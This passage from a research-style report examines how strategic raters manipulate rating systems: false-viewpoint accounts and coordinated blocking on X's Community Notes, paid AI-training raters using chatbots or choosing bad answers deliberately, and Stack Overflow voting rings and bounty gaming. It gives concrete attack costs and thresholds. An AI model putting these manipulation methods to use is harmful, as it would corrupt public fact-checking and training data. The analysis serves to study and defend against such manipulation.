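| 60% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.05 | No |

In this example, helpfulness is the average of the two sides' support minus 0.17, so a note needs average support above 57%. This requirement is weaker than the word "agreement" suggests. If everyone on one side supports a note, it needs support from only one in seven people on the other. The 2022 penalties would lower each helpfulness score by about 13%, which would raise that requirement to about one in four.

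Polis uses a stricter formula, which multiplies the groups' approval rates. It would give the second note in the table a score of 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 and the last one 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the note that both sides moderately like would rank higher.

### Why a false viewpoint is valuable

In the example without penalties, the number of raters on each side does not affect a note's helpfulness. If 900 people at +1 approve a note and ten at −1 reject it, its helpfulness is still 0.33, although 99% of raters approve. Another thousand approvals from +1 would not change the score, which is how the rule is meant to protect against mass voting.

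But if two more accounts at −1 approve, support on that side rises to two in twelve, helpfulness reaches 0.41, and X publishes the note. A few accounts that appear to belong to the other side help a note more than any number of open supporters. Since the system infers viewpoints from past ratings, an attacker can try to create such accounts by giving them a suitable rating history. This is a build-and-spend attack in which the attacker builds up an apparent viewpoint instead of a record of accuracy.

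In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) measured how well strategic raters could manipulate X's Community Notes. The team, which included four Community Notes staff members, ran its tests offline on the platform's public data. In simulation, one person could control accounts whose inferred viewpoints covered most of the normal range. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings from well-placed accounts would lift recent notes over the publication threshold.

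Fewer than ten ratings were enough to push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness over the threshold. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was 27–32%, depending on how extreme the accounts' viewpoints could be. No note that the system rated clearly unhelpful could be moved with so few ratings, so the attack is better suited to promoting a mediocre or slanted note than an absurd one. Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for maintaining phone-verified accounts.

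They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note has a viewpoint near −0.5 and approves of it. If someone at −1 then rejects it, the line that best fits ratings against viewpoints tilts upwards to the right. This raises the line's height at zero, which is the note's score, because the system is extrapolating to people who haven't rated the note. The tilt also gives the note a more extreme viewpoint, so the limit of 0.5 on a note's viewpoint should stop the crudest cases.

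### A minority that blocks notes

Truong and colleagues studied the opposite aim, keeping good notes from appearing. They simulated notes and raters because the true quality of real notes and the motives of real raters are unknown. Each simulated dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread across notes and raters in the same uneven way as on X. They assigned each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They then ran X's published algorithm on the ratings and compared its decisions with these true values.

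They then made some raters bad. A bad rater judged unhelpful notes honestly but treated notes that deserved publication as if they were unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published none of the notes that deserved it, only unhelpful ones. If bad raters misreported only about 70% of the time, more than 20% of raters had to be bad to cause the same failure. The bad raters didn't need to coordinate in either case.

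The worked example helps explain why such a small group matters. A note needs 57% support on average. If 12% of raters on each side always reject it, it needs 65% support among everyone else, and if 20% do, it needs 71%. The group can therefore block borderline notes without outvoting the other raters.

That doesn't explain why even excellent notes failed. They probably failed because the viewpoint scale itself changed. The honest raters in this simulation disagreed only mildly, so the clearest division in the data was between honest raters and bad ones. The equation could then attribute approval of good notes mostly to the shared taste of one group rather than to the notes themselves.

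Coordinated raters were more selective, rejecting only good notes from one side of the viewpoint scale and judging everything else honestly. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every good note on the targeted side, while notes on the other side fared as well as before. The share of targeted notes that the system published fell from about 20% to about 1%.

The researchers also found that the share of coordinated raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how the honest raters behaved. The system was most vulnerable when honest raters were polarized or rated mainly one side's notes, whether their own side's or the other's. This complicates the usual advice to encourage people to rate notes they are likely to dislike. Such ratings made the system more accurate when all raters were honest, but they also let fewer coordinated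 raters break it.

The platform could detect an attack from a sudden drop in published notes on one side. But it would have to know which side each note is on, and attacks also make the system's estimates of notes' viewpoints less reliable.

### Why the agreement filter fails

Community Notes has a reputation rule meant to remove such raters. The system first scores all notes, then discards the ratings of anyone who matched fewer than about two-thirds of the resulting "helpful" and "not helpful" labels, and scores the notes again. In the 2022 version, only early ratings counted towards this test, so that raters couldn't copy labels that were already public. This test and another based on the notes that raters had written themselves together removed about half of all raters and ratings.

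Suppose the filter considers 100 of a rater's ratings, 60 on helpful notes and 40 on unhelpful ones, and half of the helpful notes are on the targeted side. A coordinated rater who gets only those 30 notes wrong is right 70% of the time and passes, while an honest rater who is right 65% of the time fails.

If the coordinated group succeeds, the thirty targeted notes lose their "helpful" label. Those that fall back to "needs more ratings" drop out of the test, and the coordinated rater then matches all seventy that remain. If the notes become "not helpful", the honest raters who approved them look unreliable. The same feedback let colluders take over consensus-based scores.

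In the simulations, the filter removed nearly all bad raters while they were rare, but it stopped working once there were enough of them to shift the consensus, at about 12% when they were uncoordinated. When they were coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest. Switching the filter off hardly changed the results, so the filter offers little protection, and its failure isn't the main cause of the breakdown.

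### Good notes that honest raters leave unpublished

Much of the system's error would occur even without bad raters. When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the system missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication, but it missed far more when ratings were as sparse as on the real platform.

How many more is unclear, because the paper's figures differ. Its results section puts the share of good notes left unpublished above 40% in all conditions with honest raters, while its discussion gives 30–40% for the baseline. The main text and the supplement also give different values for how widely viewpoints varied in that baseline. The system probably leaves at least about a third of good notes unpublished under favourable conditions. The share of good notes left unpublished rose above 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When the notes themselves were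 highly polarized, almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful.

X published 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite. These figures are consistent with a cautious system, but many submitted notes are wrong, unnecessary or duplicates, so the 8.3% doesn't measure how many good notes went unpublished.

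### How far to trust the simulations

The simulated raters followed the same equation that the system uses to interpret them, and they disagreed only along one viewpoint scale. Truong and colleagues regard this as the easiest test the system could face, which makes its failures more worrying.

The simulation also made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because the bad raters knew exactly which notes deserved publication, while real people would often be unsure. The 12% figure comes from one simulated dataset per combination of settings, whereas the results on coordinated raters are averages over 100.

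The percentages are also hard to convert into numbers of accounts. The public data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000, but that is the number needed to suppress good notes across the whole platform. Changing the status of one note requires only enough ratings on that note, which Selvam and colleagues found can be fewer than ten. The two studies measure different threats, and attacks on single notes, which need far fewer raters, are probably more common.

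### What X has added

Both studies concentrate on the core equation. X surrounds it with further checks, which Selvam and colleagues describe:

- It looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated, and can drop their ratings or see how much a note's score changes without them.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note then scores too low, it has to gather more ratings.
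- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- It recalculates scores using only ratings that X itself asked for. If the result differs too much from the full score, X doesn't publish the note.

The first check becomes more effective each time someone reuses the same accounts. The third does little against false viewpoints, because an attacker would already have accounts on both sides. The last is the most promising, and X introduced it in response to this research. Like capped random assignment of peer reviewers, it makes it hard for people to choose what they judge. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, and the estimated cost would rise from $30 to about $3,000.

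Most of these checks add requirements that a note must meet before X shows it. This makes it harder to get a bad note shown, but the only defence against a group trying to block a good note is the search for correlated accounts. Extra requirements may even help such a group by giving a note more ways to fail. X's defences are therefore weakest against blocking, the kind of attack that Truong and colleagues simulated.

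### Evidence from the platform

Community Notes' equation for choosing notes did better than simple voting in surveys by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter. In December 2021, they compared notes chosen by the equation with notes chosen by the old rule, which required at least 84% of raters to call a note helpful. Democrats found the equation's choices about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw the equation's choices were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and those who saw the old rule's choices were 22% less likely.

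In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26%. The earlier figure may have been partly luck, because the researchers had used the earlier survey to choose among several formulas. The April survey also used notes that fell short of the publication threshold. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts.

Those results come from a small American pilot in which few people had a reason to cheat. Attempts to remove notes have since become public. In March 2025, a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as unhelpful. The note reached "helpful" status about three hours after the post and lost it after about a day. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. Nobody has shown that the subscribers caused the change, and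 notes also lose their status through ordinary ratings.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a group that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from Conservative Party accounts' tweets. The number of visible notes on 84 tweets fell by more than usual. It is unclear who ran the effort.

Raters don't have to coordinate to block a note. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim came from a screenshot taken during a one-minute lag in a news agency's data feed, and official records disproved it. Users wrote more than fifty notes correcting the claim, and many people rated them, but X published none, according to Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*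 (2026). In the worked example, a note also goes unpublished when everyone on one side supports it but fewer than one in seven on the other side do. The rule cannot distinguish a disputed opinion from a fact that one side refuses to accept.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, attribute this to the design. An October 2026 count by the watchdog NewsGuard fits their view. NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the American midterm elections, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports. The count doesn't separate posts whose notes failed to win agreement from posts for which nobody wrote a note.

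Contributors also have a reason to rate in line with the result they expect. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that X gives each contributor a "rating impact" score, which rises when their rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. Like a bonus for agreement, this rewards people for predicting what others will accept.

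Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has advised Meta not to introduce the system during crises or long conflicts, and initially to exclude countries with a history of large disinformation networks. This advice fits the evidence that the rule works best where few people are trying to defeat it and the two sides still accept some of the same facts.

### Applying the rule to AI training

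A company could apply cross-viewpoint agreement to preference data by training only on comparisons where raters from both sides choose the same answer. This would stop one faction from pulling the model towards its own opinions, however many raters it had. It would also remove much of the data on divisive topics, including comparisons where one answer is more accurate.

Blocking a comparison in training leaves the model's behaviour on that topic unchanged, just as blocking a note on X leaves a misleading post uncorrected. Raters who like the current behaviour can therefore preserve it without winning any votes, by disagreeing with any change.

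A company has an advantage over X because it assigns tasks to its raters instead of letting them choose, so someone who wants to influence a particular comparison can't count on seeing it. But assigning tasks doesn't protect a whole topic. The simulated raters in the study by Truong and colleagues didn't choose their notes either, and they still suppressed one side's good notes by rejecting the ones they were given.

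## Manipulation in paid rating work

Most of the strategic raters described so far exist only in proofs and simulations. Evidence about real ones comes either from experiments and surveys, which measure how many people are inattentive, make false claims or use chatbots, or from contractors and journalists, who can show that something happens but not how often. Evidence that paid raters try to steer a model is almost entirely anecdotal.

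### Approval rates as a filter

On Mechanical Turk, customers who post tasks can accept or reject each piece of work, and can limit a task to workers whose approval rate is above some threshold, often 95%. Two experiments published in 2014 tested this filter. In the first, 458 Americans with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower rates filled in a personality survey for 50 cents each. About 70% of each group also got three trick questions, including whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television.

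In the high-approval group, 2.6% failed at least one trick question, compared with 33.9% of the low-approval group. The low-approval group also answered related survey questions less consistently. Adding trick questions improved some of that group's data but made no difference to the high-approval group's, so the researchers recommended relying on the approval filter alone.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 537 people with high approval rates in less than two days, but in ten days they found only about thirty with rates below 90%, even after raising the pay. Either careless people were leaving the platform or requesters were approving almost everything. The researchers thought the first explanation more likely, because approval rates had predicted quality so well in the first experiment.

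Later evidence suggests that a high approval rate is a weak sign of good work. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that approval rates on Mechanical Turk are often above 97% regardless of the quality of the work. Many requesters never reject anything, because rejected workers complain. *A panel for lemons?* (2019), which reports five studies of 1,875 workers, starts from the same concern that generous approval makes the score less informative. The Brexit project's even stricter filter still let in workers who didn't read the posts.

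Researchers also began to fear that people were faking their location or using software to fill in surveys, as TurkPrime's *Concerns about Bots on Mechanical Turk* (2018) describes. Filtering by approval rate remains common, though. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited people on Prolific with approval rates of 95–100% and also gave them test questions. Combining the two is sensible because a poor approval rate is still a warning, but a threshold that nearly everyone passes can't identify the best raters. The 2014 experiments also measured attention to a survey, not skill at judging difficult answers.

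### False claims to pass screening

The same experiments show that self-reports can be unreliable. In the first, 36% of those with approval rates below 95% claimed a higher rate. In the second, about 43% of people who had completed 100 tasks or fewer claimed to have done more, and about 24% of those who made this false claim put the number above 250. Bad memory may explain some of the smaller errors. These people gained nothing from the false claims, because the platform had already used its own records to decide who could take part.

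People have more reason to lie about their expertise when it decides who gets the work, and a few liars can then fill most of the places. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people, twenty of whom are pharmacists, whether they are pharmacists. If all twenty answer truthfully and only 5% of the other 980 lie, the company admits twenty pharmacists and 49 impostors, so 71% of the selected raters are impostors. At the same rate of lying, this share rises as the expertise gets rarer, which makes self-declared skills least reliable for the rare specialties where expertise matching most depends on them.

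*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) gives an example of the harm weak vetting can do. The researchers hired 41 crowd workers to decide whether "they" in a text meant one person or several, but had to disregard 23 of them for being inattentive and doing poor work. Local students were right 80.8% of the time and did better than crowd workers who were self-described English experts. The result doesn't show whether those workers lied, overestimated themselves or rushed.

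The crowd cost $93.33 per 100 usable examples, compared with $68.75 per 100 examples for the students, because the researchers had to pay everyone, including workers they did not retain. Without those workers' pay, the crowd cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The paper's figure of $59.82 per 100 correct examples is based on this lower cost and implies an accuracy of about 69%. If the retained workers were that accurate, counting everyone's pay raises the crowd's cost to about $136 per 100 correct examples, compared with about $85 for the students.

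### Why ratings rise over time

Customers who review freelancers can also misreport, usually out of kindness or to avoid trouble. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85%, so a perfect rating, which had once put a freelancer in the top third, came to show only that they weren't in the bottom 15%.

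To check whether freelancers had improved, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from employers' written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but by less than the stars had. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise in ratings over a six-year period to lower standards. Employers who described work as "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. An earlier version of the research, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards, so the share depends on the method.

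The market also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future employers could see. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four or five stars. Average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same contracts rose.

After ten months, the market started publishing averages of these private ratings, grouped so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain this, because employers were still nearly anonymous. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to harm freelancers' chances of finding work.

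The same reluctance can keep rating inflation going. When many freelancers have three stars, another three-star rating does little harm. Once almost everyone has five, a four-star rating can lose someone a job, so employers avoid giving it, and four stars becomes an even worse sign. An AI company that uses reviewers' ratings to decide who stays on a project gives reviewers a similar reason to be lenient, and hiding the reviewers' names may not be enough to prevent that leniency.

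### Making people live with their ratings

Boomerang is designed to make honest ratings benefit the person who gives them. When a requester posts a new task, workers they rated highly get access first, so a requester who gives a careless worker top marks is more likely to get that worker again. Workers also rate requesters, and tasks from the requesters they rated highly appear at the top of their task list.

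Gaikwad and colleagues tested this with 35 requesters who rated the work of workers recruited on Mechanical Turk. Some requesters used an ordinary three-level scale, and the others used labels describing how each rating would affect who did their later tasks. Each requester then privately chose the best of three workers, ten times. The researchers counted how many of these choices the earlier ratings predicted.

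| | Ordinary ratings | Boomerang ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Requesters' private choices predicted, out of 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Top marks given by requesters, out of 21 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Workers' private choices predicted, out of 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Top marks given by workers, out of 7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The results for workers come from a second experiment, in which 42 people rated requesters after doing two tasks for each. Requesters' ordinary ratings predicted their ten choices only slightly better than random guessing, which would get 3.3 right, so the ratings contained almost no information about whom they preferred. Boomerang roughly doubled the margin over guessing in both experiments, though most of the requesters' choices still didn't match their ratings.

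Some of the improvement may come from the labels. Choosing "I like this" expresses an opinion, while choosing to give a worker early access is a hiring decision, which is closer to what the private choices measured. The participants also had no lasting stake in the platform. Gaikwad and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because people who expected to keep using the system would care more about its consequences.

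In one of two smaller experiments on rejections, twelve requesters decided whether to accept titles that people had written for groups of search queries. Those who knew that workers would see their rejection rates made the correct decision 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. In the other, forty workers had fifteen minutes to earn as much as they could, and the researchers randomly assigned each requester a rejection rate. Of the 180 tasks completed, 75% belonged to requesters with an assigned rate of 3% or less.

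Workers who dislike rejection could avoid a requester who rejects only bad work. Boomerang therefore shows each worker how often the requester rejects people with similar ratings, so a good worker has no reason to avoid a requester who is strict only with careless workers.

An AI company could apply the idea by sending reviewers more work from the raters they praise. This would discourage reviewers from praising bad work out of politeness, since they would have to correct more of it later. But it would encourage colluders to praise bad work, because a reviewer who wants to keep approving a friend's false reports would want more of them.

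### How many raters use chatbots

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known measurement of chatbot use by crowd workers, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked people on Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. Using keystroke records and software trained to recognize AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a chatbot. They warned that the result may not apply to tasks less suited to chatbots.

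*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used chatbots to answer open-ended questions. This is similar to the 2023 estimate, but the two figures don't establish a trend because the platforms, tasks and methods all differ. Participants may also underreport chatbot use because admitting it could cost them their pay.

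Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using chatbots at least once. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others were missing it. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

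The researchers who noticed chatbot use mostly relied on weak clues. About 64% mentioned an AI-like writing style, and the same share mentioned unusually fast work. Only 11% used detection software. About a fifth had the better evidence of workers telling them. Once they suspected a chatbot, 57% excluded the responses and 39% rejected the submissions, while 14% kept the responses without special treatment.

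Most of those who noticed chatbot use had expected it and taken precautions, usually warnings and attention checks. About a third of those who took precautions had disabled copying and pasting. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, later research found that such measures reduce chatbot use but don't eliminate it.

These figures all concern written answers. In the simplest AI rating task, a person only clicks on the better of two answers, which leaves no prose to examine. If raters copy their choices from the same chatbot, they also agree with one another, so ordinary agreement scores don't detect the copying. None of these studies measured how often this happens in preference data. The rate could be higher than a third because copying a choice is easier than copying a written answer, or lower if clicking takes so little effort that people don't bother with a chatbot.

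### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

The 404 Media report of September 2026 gives detailed evidence that the problem has reached AI companies' own raters. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted doing so and supplied what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which is too vague to give a usable estimate because it could mean 1% or 20%.

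Reviewers look for signs of AI-written work, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion. They are told that detection software is unreliable and that they may not use it. They are also forbidden to use AI, even for translation or grammar. In Slack channels, reviewers and other contractors post examples and ask one another whether they are AI-written. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but people post examples that already look suspicious, and colleagues' opinions don't prove who wrote them.

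Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse and removes people as soon as it confirms a violation. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

The contractor who sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose was a fourth source, not one of those removed for using AI. They told Cox they had felt guilty about the work when they started. The reviewers' clues wouldn't identify this kind of rater, who writes nothing unusual and may take a normal amount of time. Gold questions could catch someone who often chooses bad answers deliberately. One anonymous account can't show how common this behavior is.

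### How vendors screen experts

Labelling companies have moved from large numbers of low-paid raters towards fewer, better-qualified ones. According to Fortune (2025), Scale AI began with contractors who labelled text and images, then gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. Mercor first became known for using AI to recruit tech employees and now finds experts for AI developers.

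Credentials help against the impostors in the pharmacist example, because a company can check a licence but not a rater's unsupported claim to be a pharmacist. However, they only show who qualified for the account, not who uses it later. If a pharmacist sells or lends the account, or pastes every task into a chatbot, the company pays for expertise it doesn't get. Repeated identity checks address the sale or lending of accounts, and monitoring the work addresses chatbot use.

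Some projects use several rounds of review. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) describes Stagecraft, a project in which 3,000 to 4,000 specialists write realistic tasks from their own occupations. Handshake AI, which hires them, reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI then reviews it once. If each review independently caught 70% of bad submissions, only 2.7% of them would pass all three. The real figure is probably higher, because reviewers who lack expertise in soil science, for example, are likely to miss the same flaws in a task about it.

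More review can also protect honest raters. Suppose 10% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a reviewer identifies 80% of them but also wrongly accuses 5% of the others. The reviewer then accuses 800 guilty people and 450 innocent ones, so 36% of the accused are innocent. If a second, equally accurate reviewer judges each accused person independently, 640 guilty people and about 22 innocent ones remain accused, and the innocent share falls to 3.4%. This benefit depends on the second reviewer not knowing the first one's decision.

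### Do working conditions cause the gaming?

Critics argue that unexplained scores, tight time limits and unpaid work push raters into the behaviour that the scores are meant to catch. As with audits, a rater has a reason to be careful only if the extra pay from careful work makes up for the extra effort. The extra pay is the pay for a task multiplied by the difference in acceptance rates between careful work and shortcuts.

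Suppose a task pays $4 and careful work takes extra effort that the rater values at $1. If reviewers accept 95% of careful work and 55% of shortcuts, careful work raises the rater's average pay by $1.60, which is worth the effort. If reviewers unpredictably reject good work and accept only 75% of it, the gain falls to $0.80 and the rater is better off taking shortcuts. Low pay has the same effect.

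A time limit too short for careful reading makes good work harder to finish. If reviewers also treat speed as a sign that a rater used AI, honest raters look suspicious, and the company may end up dismissing them for meeting its deadline.

But the same calculation supports the companies' secrecy about how they detect AI. If raters learn which clues reviewers look for and hide them, so that reviewers accept 75% of shortcuts instead of 55%, the gain from careful work also falls from $1.60 to $0.80. Publishing the clues can therefore do as much harm as rejecting good work at random. Companies also have a strong reason to check for AI, because they could get a chatbot's opinion themselves for almost nothing, and a rater who sells them one as human judgment gives them nothing they wanted.

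Better conditions wouldn't remove the temptation to use a chatbot, because it saves raters effort at any rate of pay. Where raters are paid per task, a higher rate also makes each extra task more profitable.

The most direct experimental evidence doesn't support a simple link between bad treatment and bad work. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) studied Mechanical Turk, where employers can refuse to pay and still keep the work. In one experiment, working only for employers with good reputations yielded 40% higher wages. But when the researchers varied an employer's reputation, employers with good reputations received work twice as fast as those with bad ones, and the quality was the same.

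People on Mechanical Turk can avoid a bad employer by choosing another task, which may be why quality didn't suffer. Contractors on a long AI project may find it harder to leave. According to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, soon after telling them it would run until the end of the year. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say what was wrong. One contractor said that a replacement project offered the same tasks for $5 less an hour, and that people had wanted to boycott it but couldn't afford to.

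Reputation scores are also a weaker deterrent when work is insecure, because a good score is valuable only if there is future work to lose. Suppose a project pays a rater $200 a week more than their next-best job, and a shortcut saves them effort worth $100 a week but carries a 5% weekly risk of dismissal. If they expect the project to last another forty weeks, dismissal would cost them $8,000, so the expected cost of the shortcut is $400 a week, more than it saves. If they expect only four more weeks, the expected cost is $40 a week, less than it saves.

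Dismissals deter cheating only if raters believe honest work will protect them. Google cut more than 200 contractors who had worked on its AI products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. The company told some of them that their project was winding down, but others believed they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay and conditions. If raters think they may be dismissed whatever they do, they have less reason to work carefully to keep a high score.

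The argument that poor working conditions lead raters to cheat is plausible but mostly untested. The contractor who admitted using AI told Cox that the work gave them no joy or sense of contributing to society, which may be a real motive or an excuse. A company could test the argument by randomly giving some raters longer time limits, guaranteed weeks of work or a right to appeal, then comparing their accuracy on hidden gold questions with that of other raters. An appeal need not reveal the clues that reviewers use. A second reviewer could judge the disputed work without knowing the first verdict, or ask the rater to explain a few choices in a live conversation.

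## Manipulation in community question answering and public model voting

The evidence on AI companies' strategic raters is mostly anecdotal, partly because the companies keep their rating records private. Better records are available from public websites. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's technical questions and vote on the answers, and researchers have searched the site's published data for signs of cheating. On Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena, members of the public vote on answers from AI models, and researchers have used its data to simulate cheating.

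### From votes to powers

Stack Overflow calculates a reputation score by adding up points. Wang, German and colleagues (2021), in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, list the main values for the period they studied, which ended in 2017:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Someone upvotes your answer | +10 |
| The person who asked accepts your answer | +15 |
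| Someone upvotes your question | +5 |
| You accept an answer to your question | +2 |
| The site accepts an edit you suggested | +2 |
| Someone downvotes your question or answer | −2 |
| You downvote someone's answer | −1 |

Users can also offer a bounty, which transfers some of their own points to the person whose answer they choose.

Every upvote counts the same, regardless of the voter's reputation. A high reputation gives users powers over other people's work, such as editing posts and closing questions. At the highest levels, users have many of the tools that moderators have. A high score can also help a programmer's career, which is another reason to want one.

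### Voting rings, bounties and revenge

The main study of fraud on the site is *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021). The researchers searched two of the site's discussion forums for "voting ring" and read a random sample of 1,697 of the 8,551 posts they found. The 2021 version sorts the frauds into six kinds, and the version published in 2024, *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing*, reduces these to four.

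In a voting ring, several people upvote one another's posts regardless of quality. One member asks a question, another answers within minutes, and the first accepts the answer before outsiders can compete. Accepted answers also give new accounts enough reputation to start voting. Suppose five friends all upvote a question and its answer. The asker earns 22 points and the answerer earns 55, for a total of 77. If they take turns, 65 such exchanges give each of them about 1,000 points. One forum post described what looked like many students from a single university creating dozens of accounts to do this, mostly with plagiarized answers.

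In bounty gaming, a user offers a bounty and gives it to an accomplice instead of the person with the best answer. The transfer creates no new points, but it can carry the accomplice over the threshold for a new privilege. In one case from the forums, a user with a high reputation placed bounties on three questions to help a friend reach the level that gives moderation privileges. A bounty can also produce a net gain in points by drawing attention to a question. Ten upvotes on the question make up for a 50-point bounty, and if an accomplice collects the bounty, the pair keeps those 50 points as well.

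Revenge voters downvote the posts of someone who has annoyed them, perhaps by criticizing one of their posts. The points system limits the damage to the victim's reputation, because it takes five downvotes on an answer to cancel the points from one upvote. The post itself is less protected, because one downvote cancels one upvote in its visible score. Victims complained that their questions became harder to find.

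Discussion posts are good evidence that these frauds exist, but not of how common they are. Only 74 of the 1,697 posts described a fraud. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that voting rings are the most prevalent kind because people mention them most, but they found the posts by searching for "voting ring".

### Finding the rings

Stack Overflow doesn't publish who voted for whom, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had to infer voting rings from questions and answers. They started with 21,072 users who had each answered a question from someone who had also answered one of theirs. They drew a link for every such answer and used a standard algorithm to divide the network into groups with more internal links than chance would produce. They then kept the groups with no links to outsiders and checked for further signs, such as how quickly members answered, whether they accepted every answer, and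 whether they posted near-copies of the same text.

The best version flagged isolated groups whose members had answered one another at least eight times, always within 24 hours. It found 37 groups with 111 members in total. Stack Overflow had taken back reputation points from 73% of these users, and in 54% of the groups every member had lost points.

A second algorithm flagged users whose reputation had risen unusually fast between two quarterly copies of the site's data, regardless of their connections. The average gain among active users was about 15 points. The site's corrections had removed points from 61% of the sampled users who had gained more than about 28 times that average, and from 87% of those who had gained more than 130 times the average. The published summary gives an overall figure of around 60–80%.

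The two algorithms found entirely different people in the samples the researchers checked. Users flagged for fast growth had much higher reputations, and the researchers suggest that these users tend not to form closed groups, which makes them harder to detect. The group method can also miss colluders who answer a few outsiders' questions, because their group is then no longer isolated.

### Why a lost point doesn't prove fraud

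Treating the site's corrections as proof that a flagged user cheated can make a detection method look better or worse than it is.

The method looks worse when it finds a cheat whom Stack Overflow missed, because the researchers have to count that as a false alarm. The site also deletes some of the worst offenders completely, so they disappear from the data and can't count as successes.

The fraud detection method looks more accurate when an honest user loses points because of someone else's behaviour. If a voter closes their account, the site may cancel their votes, and the people who received those votes lose the points. The site also reverses votes when one person upvotes many of another's posts in a short time, and an enthusiastic reader may do this without the other person knowing. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some removals have innocent causes and call the users "probable"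 frauds.

This problem is most serious for the second algorithm, because people who receive more votes are more likely to lose at least one. A gain of 130 times the average is nearly 2,000 points, or about 195 upvotes on answers. If 1% of voters later closed their accounts, an honest user with that many upvotes would have an 86% chance of losing points, almost the same as the 87% in the study. The true rate of closures is unknown, but other figures also fit this explanation. Flagged users who had lost points had about twice the reputation of those who hadn't. Those the second algorithm flagged had an average reputation of 19,190 and had lost an average of 147 points, less than 1% of their score.

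The comparison with ordinary users is inconclusive. Only 7% of a random sample of users with above-average gains had lost points, but the researchers checked those users over three months and seem to have checked the flagged users over their whole histories.

The result for isolated groups is more convincing, since a closed circle of quick answers is suspicious in itself and its members had fewer votes that they could lose by chance. However, some of what the algorithm found had already been detected by Stack Overflow. In 80% of the 30 groups with at least one penalized member, the site imposed a penalty while the group was still posting. The members it had not penalized may be undetected cheats, as the researchers suspect, or colleagues who sincerely help one another.

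### Does reputation measure expertise?

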